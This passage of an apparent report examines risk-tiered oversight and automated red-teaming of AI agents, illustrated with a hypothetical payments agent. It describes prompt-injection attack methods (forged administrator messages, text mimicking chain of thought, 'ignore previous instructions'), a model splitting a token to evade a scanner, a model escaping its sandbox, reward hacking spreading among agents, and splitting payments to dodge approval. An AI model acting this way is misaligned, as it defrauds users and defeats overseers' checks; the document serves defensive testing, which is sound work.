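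Such a test also needs someone to decide which operations were high-risk. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that this question has no objective answer, which limits what a test of any tiering scheme can establish. In AgentRunner, an AI model does the initial sorting, and Pan and Hou report that about 3.4% of tasks start in the wrong tier. At that rate, the manufacturer would misclassify about seven of its 200 daily invoices. Light review covered 54.7% of tasks, but only 40.2% of the test tasks were pure queries. Either the two figures describe different sets of tasks, or some changes went through Light review against the rule.

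### The accounts-payable agent under both schemes

Neither scheme was designed for a manufacturer's payments, so applying them requires some assumptions. For Kang's table, we treat suppliers as customers and assume that the company puts bank details and payments on its own list of strategic functions. For AgentRunner, we assume that "objects" reaches 1 at 200 invoices, that all the work stays within one business unit, and that no similar task has failed recently.

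| Action | Kang's table | AgentRunner score | AgentRunner tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one supplier's email | Tier 3 | 0.00 | Light |
| Enter an invoice in the ledger | Tier 3 | 0.11 | Standard |
| Answer a supplier's question | Tier 2 | 0.11 | Standard |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Tier 1 | 0.11 | Standard |
| Schedule one payment | Tier 1 | 0.11 | Standard |
| Schedule all 200 payments together | Tier 1 | 0.50 | Standard |

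AgentRunner gives a change of bank details the same score as a ledger entry because its formula has no term for money, reversibility or sensitive data. The critic or the gateway might still stop a fraudulent change, but the score would not trigger closer checks by either.

Kang's table separates the two actions only because the company put bank details on its strategic list. If someone had labelled the supplier register "internal" and left it off the list, the change to bank details could have ended up in Tier 3. The table above leaves out Kang's rule on dependencies, which concerns software. If the rule were applied to data, it would put every ledger entry in Tier 1, because payments draw on the ledger. Putting every payment in Tier 1 also means that a person approves all 200 a day, most of them to accounts the company has used for years.

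### Averages and highest factors

A weighted score can still understate a severe risk after the missing factors are added. Suppose the manufacturer weights the six factors listed earlier equally and keeps AgentRunner's thresholds. An action that scores 0.1 on five factors and 1.0 on the sixth averages (5 × 0.1 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.25. That is low enough for Light review, even if the 1.0 represents a loss that would bankrupt the company. Adding more factors worsens the problem because each one then has a smaller weight.

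AgentRunner's own formula has this weakness. Full requires a score above 0.60, and no factor can contribute more than 0.35, so none can put a task in Full by itself. Even two may not be enough. If the agent deleted the entire supplier register, "operation" and "objects" could both be 1.0, for a total of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The deletion would then get only Standard review, and nothing would check the result afterwards.

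The alternative is to assign each action's tier by its highest factor score, so a single 1.0 puts it in the top tier whatever its other scores. This requires many more reviews. Suppose that on a typical day the agent schedules 200 payments, sends 60 emails and changes five suppliers' bank details. Emails can't be recalled, nor can payments after they leave at 4 p.m., so reversibility alone would put those 260 actions in the top tier. Requiring approval only for changes to bank details would mean five reviews a day, whereas hundreds a day would invite approval fatigue.

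A better rule combines factors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* reserves its strictest control for harm that is both irreversible and larger than the organisation is prepared to accept. Nobody can undo such harm after detecting it, so the organisation has to prevent it. It can either deny the agent permission to take the action or send the action through a separate process that has its own authorisation and does not use an agent.

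The manufacturer would make about five calls a day to suppliers about changed accounts. Payments to long-standing accounts could proceed up to a set amount. Ordinary emails could go out without review, but software would block any that contained an account number.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) has a useful rule for actions that nobody anticipated. Software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of safe ones, and sends whatever remains to a person. In Kang's table, by contrast, a task that matches no rule gets the least oversight. The drawback of defaulting to a person is that someone has to keep the list of safe actions up to date. The software holds up harmless work if the categories are too broad, but very fine categories take a lot of work to maintain.

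### Harmless steps that add up

Several actions that look harmless individually can add up to a harmful sequence, which is a serious objection to classifying actions one at a time. Suppose an attacker emails the manufacturer, posing as a supplier, and asks the agent to update the supplier's telephone number, which looks like routine maintenance. Two days later the attacker sends new bank details. The agent correctly holds the change, and a clerk calls the supplier's number on file to confirm it, but that number now belongs to the attacker.

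An agent can also break up an action without an attacker's help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. The model stated openly in its comments and reasoning that it was getting round the scanner.

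The usual reply is to keep reassessing the risk during a run. After this and other incidents, OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The result is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no catch rate and developed the safeguards using observed failures.

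Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scheme that sorts actions into tiers and limits how many can be blocked in a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may read files freely. It may also edit files within the project, because programmers can review those edits through version control. A classifier examines most other actions before they run, and treats a chain of commands as one action so that the agent cannot hide a dangerous command among harmless ones. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

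The classifier still let through 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's test. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat an earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

Reassessment within a session would not stop the telephone fraud, because the two emails arrive two days apart and the agent may handle them in separate runs. The company needs to keep the history of changes in the supplier's record. A recent change of contact details could then raise the tier of any later change of bank details, and the clerk would call a number recorded before both changes.

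### Lowering a tier

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends earned autonomy, and Kang sets specific conditions for this kind of autonomy. Moving a type of task down a tier requires at least 20 consecutive clean deployments, no anomalies, fewer than 5% of the agent's proposals rejected, and approval from the compliance department. A single event, such as an anomaly, a security incident, a wider scope or a change in regulation, moves it up immediately.

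The asymmetry is sensible, but 20 deployments are a much shorter record than the manufacturer's clean week of 1,000 invoices. An agent that fails in 5% of deployments has a 36% chance of completing 20 without a failure (0.95²⁰, if failures are independent), so the compliance department should treat 20 as a minimum.

Approval habits are a worse basis for lowering a tier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn from the user and, for example, stop asking about web searches if the user always approves them. That is reasonable for web searches, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Software that learned from users who approve prompts because they are tired of them would also stop asking about risky actions.

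Uncertainty should also count against lowering a tier. Kang intends an uncertain classification to lead to more oversight, although the order of the rules sometimes prevents this. In AgentRunner, by contrast, when the critic's stated confidence is below 0.6, its objection becomes a warning that does not block the action. Pan and Hou do this to reduce false alarms, which they report in 5–8% of the critic's reviews. A false alarm about a payment to a new account requires only one telephone call, so the manufacturer should keep the block for these payments.

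### OpenAI's rule of August 2026

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI sets out tiers, based on the model's capability and the type of work, to decide which of its own workloads it must monitor. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) involving tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it has required monitoring of every use with tools since 7 August, including ordinary work by staff.

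A tiering scheme should account for a model's capability because a stronger model can do more with the same permissions. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they ran, while a newer one spent an hour finding a way out. The manufacturer should therefore review its agent's tier after a model update, even if the agent's tools have not changed.

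The rule replaced a narrower one, under which OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal use of its strongest models and their largest training runs, and left some other work with tools unmonitored. Then one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities. The main weakness of tiers based on capability is that the organisation has to estimate what a model can do before it has seen the model do it. If the estimate is too low, the model goes without the monitoring that might have revealed the mistake.

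OpenAI had a reason to limit the new monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. With Astra, it extended the monitoring before it was certain of the model's abilities. On 7 August it knew only that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which it confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* shows that by November the company was also organising its safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

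The August rule is stronger evidence of practice than Kang's proposal, because a company has accepted substantial costs to follow it. That doesn't show whether the rule catches more misbehaviour. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports an outside test from that summer, but the test covered the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before the new requirements.

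## Controlled tests: how automated red-teaming works and what it finds

An agent in a high risk tier needs to be tested with more attacks than a team can write by hand, particularly if someone has to repeat the test after every model update. Most published automated tests concern prompt injection, so there is much better evidence on how agents respond to hostile emails than on mistakes they make without an attacker, such as guessing an account number.

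### The attack loop

A typical test has five steps. The manufacturer could apply them to its accounts-payable agent like this:

1. The testers define what the attacker controls and what counts as success. The attacker might control the text of one supplier's email and nothing else, and succeed if the supplier register ends up with an account number that the attacker chose.
2. An attacking model writes the email. It knows the goal and usually something about the task the agent will be doing.
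3. Software puts the email into a copy of the mailbox, and the agent works through it using copies of the ledger, the register and the payment scheduler.
4. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. This can be a simple program that looks up the account number, or another AI model that reads the trajectory.
5. The attacking model receives the result and revises the email. The loop stops when an attack works or the attempts run out.

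The first step strongly affects the result. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's attacking model change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and gave it no credit for attacks that needed more. Without such a rule, the model could win by editing settings that no outsider can reach. The attacker's knowledge also matters, because an attacker that can read the agent's whole trajectory after each attempt learns far more than one that finds out only whether the attack worked. Someone attacking a real company by email may not even find out whether the attack worked.

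### Fixed lists, searches and trained attackers

The simplest test replays a fixed list of known attacks. This is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but developers train their models to resist published attacks, so a list soon goes out of date. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tried the standard attack from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. It worked in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and in only four of 97 (4.1%) against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They also cite a study of twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to the defences, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

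A search runs the whole loop, with an attacking model that revises its text after each failure. Most search methods start afresh on every scenario, without using what worked on earlier ones. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIMiner, a search that keeps a library of strategies. For each scenario, one model picks up to three relevant strategies and another makes up to ten attempts with them. A third model then reviews the results, adds new strategies to the library and notes where the old ones failed.

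Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model itself by rewarding it for successful attacks. This often takes tens of thousands of practice runs, and the resulting attacker may do badly against a target it has not trained on.

Wang and colleagues compared the three approaches on InjecAgent, another set of simulated tasks, with the small model GPT-5-nano as the target. Fixed attacks never worked. Older searches succeeded in 1% to 18% of scenarios, attackers trained by reinforcement learning in 24% to 100%, and PIMiner in all of them. The comparison is a bit uneven, because PIMiner and the trained attackers had ten attempts per scenario and the other methods' figures came from an earlier paper. Still, a company that had tested its agent only with fixed attacks would have concluded that it was safe.

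PIMiner also worked against some stronger models. It succeeded in 13 of 21 scenarios with GPT-5.1, which was not used in its training, and in nine with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only one with Claude Opus 4.5. Building the library cost about $20 in fees for the target models, provided the tester already had a subscription for the attacking model. Cost should therefore not stop a mid-sized company from using an adaptive attacker instead of relying on a fixed list.

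### GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues describe the largest published project of this kind. OpenAI built GPT-Red from its GPT-5.5 model, using about as much computing power as it used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, in which attacking and defending models train against each other. Each round begins with an ordinary task for the defender, such as searching a company's files, and a goal for GPT-Red, such as making the defender upload private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, examines what the defender did and edits the draft. Software rejects the final version if it breaks the rules on what an outsider could change. Otherwise, the defender encounters the attack partway through its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one for resisting the attack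 and finishing the task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. Training then adjusts both models, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defender learns to resist old ones.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. Early in training, GPT-Red bluntly ordered defenders to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to write text resembling the defender's chain of thought, which the defender then treated as its own reasoning.

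The main test used scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people had attacked AI agents through the content the agents read. GPT-Red was not trained on these scenarios. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that difference probably comes from practice on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

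OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working vending machine business in its office, managed by an agent from the company Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red was given a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the live agent by sending a message with invented details that made the message appear to come from an administrator. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results. The manufacturer's agent would have the same weakness if it relied on the text of an email to confirm that the finance director had sent it.

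OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became much harder to fool. How much harder depends on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the conversation itself | 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| New indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | From 11% to nearly half |
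| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | None |

OpenAI's headline figure of 0.05% is the least relevant to the manufacturer, whose attackers write emails and have no access to the conversation. The 4% figure is closer to the manufacturer's situation, but it may overstate the risk because the model was tested without the other safeguards of a finished product. The test in the third row is deliberately hard because it includes attacks that OpenAI selected for having worked well on earlier models.

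OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. It built the attacker, trained the target on the attacker's output, and chose and scored the scenarios. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the results, because Damianakis and Psounis found no public code for GPT-Red when they wanted to compare several attackers. The vending-machine test is the most convincing, because another company had built the agent and the attack had visible effects.

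### Variety of attacks, and training against a known attacker

A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks should do well against GPT-Red, but its resistance to unfamiliar attackers depends partly on how varied those attacks were. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which researchers trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also report a similar problem at Anthropic, where training a model to spot injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted.

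Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI to find many different ways of breaking an agent. It uses a catalogue of 34 techniques for constructing the attack text, divided into 132 variants. The text may, for example, claim authority, imitate a system message, switch language or present the request as fiction. For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a standard attack, then writes one attack for every variant and revises each failure up to three times. An AI judge explains why an attempt failed, for example because the agent treated the text only as data, and the attacking model decides how to revise it. AutoPI can also skip the catalogue and keep revising the standard attack.

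They ran both versions against PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. On Qwen3.6-35B, the success rates below compare the adaptive attackers at roughly equal compute, while the technique counts come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Success by scenario, Qwen3.6-35B | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Scenarios broken, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attack | 10.4% | 5 | 4 of 97 |
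| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 5 of 97 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 5 of 97 |
| AutoPI, revising the standard attack | 68.2% | 20 | 6 of 97 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 31 | 6 of 97 |

The attacker with the highest success rate used a few reliable methods. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks claimed some form of authority. If the manufacturer used only that attacker and then trained its agent to distrust such claims, the agent might do very well on the next test but still be vulnerable to attacks in another language.

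AutoPI's advantage in variety is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table. Damianakis and Psounis also wrote the catalogue, so AutoPI searches the same categories they use to score it. They checked for this by labelling every successful attack without knowing which attacker had written it. When they compared equal numbers of successes, the lead narrowed to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for PIMiner. Against Haiku 5.5, the 20% to 50% higher success rate the paper claims is a difference of one or two scenarios, and AutoPI had several times as many attempts as the other attackers.

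### Attacks on business software

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly simple. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026), who both work at the software company StackOne, tested agents with simulated versions of 24 business services, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Workday. In each of the 215 scenarios, a user makes a legitimate request and the attacker controls some of the content the agent reads while carrying it out. An attacking model writes new text for every run and has up to five attempts.

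The attacks exploit gaps in the user's instructions and rarely look like orders. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account's owner. A note in the record states that such summaries now go to a different compliance address, and the agent sends the summary there. A supplier's email announcing a new account for future payments would work on the manufacturer's agent in the same way, and a filter looking for suspicious commands would probably let it through.

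Across eight models, the share of scenarios in which an attack at least partly succeeded ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates are too high to apply to ordinary business tasks because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly succeeded. They consider the ranking of the models more reliable than the rates, although this selection probably also makes Haiku look worse relative to the others.

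Their most useful finding for a company is that two types of attack hardly ever worked. When the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only the description of a record, attacks that tried to exceed it succeeded in 0% to 2% of cases on every model. The manufacturer could tell its agent to enter invoices and never to edit bank details while doing so. Adding this instruction takes little effort, but the manufacturer should still enforce the limit with permissions.

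### Attacks that get partway

Most tests record only whether an attack reached its goal. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, also measure how far it got. Their method, TrajRed, lists the tool calls that the attacker's goal requires and counts how many the agent makes in that order:

progress = matching calls, in order from the start ÷ calls on the attacker's path

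Suppose an attacker wants the manufacturer's agent to open a supplier's record, change the account number and schedule a payment. If the agent makes the change but schedules nothing, the attack scores 2/3, whereas an ordinary test would count it as a failure. TrajRed also uses the score to train the attacking model. It generates ten versions of an attack, runs them all and teaches the model to prefer those that got further, giving more weight to large differences. Early in a search, when almost no attack fully succeeds, partial scores provide much more feedback than a list of failures.

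On AgentDojo, TrajRed's attacks succeeded in an average of 41.8% of cases across four kinds of work, compared with 34.9% for AdvAgent, the best of the other automated methods. The advantage was largest on Slack tasks, at 77.1% against 58.3%, but that test had only 16 pairs of tasks and attack goals. On banking tasks, the closest to accounts payable, TrajRed succeeded in 29.3% of cases and one of the fixed templates in 31.0%, so the case for using TrajRed in payments work is weak so far.

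The target was Qwen3-4B, a small model that often failed at its normal tasks. Zhu and Yang found that attacks on an even smaller version succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but that version also completed only 10.2% of its normal tasks. A low attack success rate can mean that the agent is too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions, so testers should always report how many normal tasks the agent completed. The progress score needs a similar check, because the first call on the attacker's path may be one that the user's task requires anyway.

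### When the judge is wrong

All these rates depend on the judge. Dingeto and Leeney used Claude Haiku 4.5 both to write the attacks and to judge them, then had GPT-5.4 rejudge 178 of the attempts. The two models' verdicts on whether there was harm matched in 92.1% of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, only GPT-5.4 reported harm, so Haiku was probably not overstating its success as an attacker.

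An agreement rate of 92% is good enough to distinguish a success rate of 32% from one of 81%, but not to measure very small rates. If 0.05% of attacks succeeded and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the failures as successes, 10,000 attempts would produce five real successes and about 100 false ones, making the measured rate roughly twenty times too high. Tests of highly resistant agents therefore need either a program that checks the actual result or people who examine every apparent success. OpenAI used programs to score its direct injections. In its test with attacks from the human competition, the one apparent success against GPT-5.6 turned out on inspection to be a grading error.

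Checking programs can also be wrong, and an attacker trained to win will find their mistakes. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a breach. Wallace and colleagues say their attacking models commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. For the manufacturer, a program that compares account numbers before and after the test leaves little room for such ambiguity, though it would miss an email that revealed a supplier's details.

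### One attempt and many

GPT-Red's 84% is the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, while the 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol is the average success rate across single attempts. The two figures also come from different targets and types of injection, so they are not evidence of a fall from 84% to 0.05%.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

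1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.05%, the chance of at least one success is about 39% over 1,000 attempts. With *p* = 4%, the upper limit of OpenAI's result for indirect injections, it is about 34% over ten attempts and 87% over fifty. An attacker sending one email a day would make fifty attempts in less than two months.

Published results contradict the assumption that attempts succeed independently. PIMiner broke 28.6% of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its first attempt. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, it would have broken 97% by the tenth, but it broke only 42.9%, even though it learned from its failures. Climbing the Hill started at 42.6% on Qwen3.6-35B and should have passed 99% within ten attempts under the same assumption, but reached only 84.1% after 41.

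The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to break and others are nearly impossible. The same average of 0.05% can then produce very different results over 1,000 attempts per scenario:

| How the average of 0.05% arises | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 0.05% chance per attempt | 39% |
| One scenario in 100 has a 5% chance, the rest none | 1% |
| One scenario in 2,000 fails every time, the rest never | 0.05% |

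For a scenario picked at random, 39% is the worst case if repeated attempts are independent within each scenario. But attackers do not pick at random, and in the last row, someone who finds the one weak scenario succeeds every time. Two papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its content rules, account for such differences by giving each harmful request a separate success probability. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few attempts at each request to estimate the result of many more. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all its attempts work, which is the relevant measure for an attacker who gets only one chance.

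Repeated attempts may also all be the same attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run of 100 attempts per request in which the attack text never varied and the target's settings were meant to produce the same answer each time. The answers differed only because of a side effect of how servers group requests. Testers can address this by counting the distinct responses. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. In Dingeto and Leeney's comparison, extra attempts raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points and adapting the text added another 8.3, although the second gain could be due to chance.

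A tester should therefore report the number of attempts, the share that worked and the share of scenarios broken, and list the scenarios that failed. The list matters most to the manufacturer, because an average of 0.05% is not reassuring if all the failures involve changes to bank details.

### What test environments leave out

Tests can make agents look more vulnerable than they are. AutoPI has access to the user's request and can make hundreds of attempts without penalty, and its main tests include no defences beyond the model itself. Damianakis and Psounis replayed its successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B with three published defences in place. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks worked again, but the defences also reduced the agent's success at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. AutoPI did not revise its attacks to get past the defences, so a determined attacker would do better.

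Other omissions make agents look safer. Scenarios usually contain one malicious text and last one session. Such a test would not include the telephone fraud against the manufacturer, which takes two emails sent two days apart. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that span several messages. The tests also rarely include the people who might notice something odd, or the pressure of a 4 p.m. deadline.

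Tests with simulated tools can still find attacks that work on live agents. GPT-Red developed its vending-machine attack in a simulation, and the attack then worked on the live agent. This is only one case, and the simulation was a close copy. A company can make such a copy of its own systems more easily than an outsider can.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests also examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly let agents build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents in a team learn to cheat from one another. Its 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, though about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Nobody attacked the agents from outside, so this is one of the few large tests of misaligned actions.

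Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass a test and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore either failed the faulty test or reported it. Software flagged suspected cheats, and an AI reader checked the flags without knowing which experimental group each agent belonged to. Only 78% of the flags were correct in the first experiment, but after Vaid revised the software, more than 99% were correct in the next six.

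Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions that told agents the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it.

The agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted in this record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it still cheated.

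Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

Copying is not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Outside those networks, agents cheated more often on a second problem only when it came in the same conversation, and the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with the first one's notes. The experiments were also limited, as Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and used only programming tasks that had no honest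 way to pass.

Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting anything. Import AI (2026) describes a run in which 100 agents working together on 71 open mathematical problems had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The cheating made all the later results worthless, although only a minority of agents took part.

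Suppose the manufacturer ran ten agents that shared a log, and any payment above £10,000 needed a manager's approval. One agent might split a £15,000 invoice into two payments, and the log would mark both as accepted. Testing a single agent with an empty log would not show whether other agents would copy this. Testers could plant such an entry in a copy of the log and count how many agents start splitting invoices. They could then repeat the test with the entry marked as rejected, and again with it removed.

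## Running red-team tests continuously in an organisation

A company that wants to keep testing its agents first needs a complete list of them. The list should give each agent's model and version, prompt, tools, credentials and risk tier, and the person responsible for it. Whoever compiles it should take the permissions from the systems themselves, because design documents miss the extra access that staff grant to solve a problem and then forget to remove.

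The list should also record what an attacker can reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* distinguishes between attackers who can only send the agent messages, those who can change what its tools return, and those who can write to its memory. At the manufacturer, outsiders control the emails and attachments they send, and any contact details the agent copies from these into the supplier register. They cannot write to the ledger directly, so tests that start from a forged ledger entry can wait.

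### A safe copy of the workflow

Testers need a copy of the workflow where the agent's actions can't cause real harm. Microsoft's product documentation, *AI Red Teaming Agent*, recommends a "purple environment", a non-production system with production-like resources. The manufacturer's copy would contain invented suppliers, invoices in the same formats as the real ones, and a payment scheduler with no connection to the bank. Its passwords should work nowhere else, and all outgoing mail should go to a mailbox that only the testers read.

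The manufacturer's copy may still share services with its live system, and an agent can get out through them. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began as a test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents working on security exercises in a sandbox reached the internet through an internal server that supplied their software packages. A mail server or log store shared by the manufacturer's two systems could give an agent a similar way out.

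An isolated copy also differs from the live system. Its invented suppliers probably write tidier emails than real ones, and its register has no half-finished entries. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends releasing an agent in stages. After sandbox tests, the agent runs in "shadow mode", where it reads live data but cannot change anything, and people examine what it would have done. It then takes on a small share of the real work, and people can quickly restore the previous version if needed. The manufacturer could run a new version in shadow mode for a week and then let it process ten invoices a day. This would reveal problems with messy real invoices, but it would show little about how the agent handles attacks unless an attacker happened to send an email during that time.

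### When to test again

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of important cases and past failures that runs automatically after certain changes. These are a new model or provider, new prompt templates, a new method of ranking search results, and a major update to the documents the system uses. Agents also need retesting when someone changes their tools or permissions. For the manufacturer, the rules might look like this:

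| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | All |
| Prompt | All tests of high-tier actions, and a sample of the rest |
| Tool added or altered | Tests of that tool, alone and combined with payments and outgoing mail |
| Permission widened | Tests of every action it allows, after a review of the tier |
| No known change | A small sample every night |

The nightly sample is needed because a provider may update a model without telling its customers. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after such an update. About 50 test tickets a night would almost certainly reveal a drop that large. Detecting a small increase in a rare failure takes far more tests.

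Tests also need to keep working when the data changes. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes test templates with placeholders that software fills in from the system's current state when the test runs. Each template checks the agent's procedure, such as whether it read a database record before acting on it, so testers can reuse the template with a new model or revised instructions. The manufacturer could check that the agent always looks up the delivery record before scheduling a payment, whichever supplier the test uses. The researchers suggest using such tests to block faulty changes but did not try this on real release decisions.

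### Who owns a failure, and what blocks a release

Red-team findings often end up in a report that nobody turns into a test. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a free testing framework. The engineers who build an agent write and run its safety tests themselves, and treat failures like any other bug. An engineer who adds a tool can submit its safety test in the same code change, and a failed test can stop the change from going live. Attacks that a separate red team discovers become permanent tests, as do incidents. OpenAI similarly built new evaluations from failures in internal use that its earlier tests had missed.

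Engineers can fix a prompt or a permission, but they shouldn't decide alone how much fraud risk the finance department accepts. At the manufacturer, an engineer could repair each finding and a finance manager could confirm that the repair is sufficient. If they disagree about a high-tier action, the old version stays in use.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* requires every new deployment to pass the full set of regression tests, which check for failures the team has already found. This rule suits ordinary software better than agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run. If an agent passes each of 200 tests 99% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of passing them all in one run (0.99²⁰⁰, if the tests are independent). A team under pressure will be tempted to rerun the set until the agent passes, which has about a 76% chance of happening within ten runs even if the team fixes nothing.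 The team should therefore decide the number of runs in advance and count the results of all of them.

RAMPART deals with this variation by repeating a test and setting a pass rate. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That threshold might be acceptable for a minor rule about the format of replies, but it would be reckless for a payments agent, since an attacker who sent five emails could expect one to work. The threshold is also unreliable when the number of runs is small. An agent that fails 30% of the time still has a 38% chance of being safe in at least eight of ten runs.

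A better release rule for the manufacturer would depend on the risk tier. One confirmed failure involving bank details or payments would block the release. Failures in supplier correspondence would block it only if their rate reached a set limit, and a wrong ledger entry would only create a repair task.

### How many clean runs are enough

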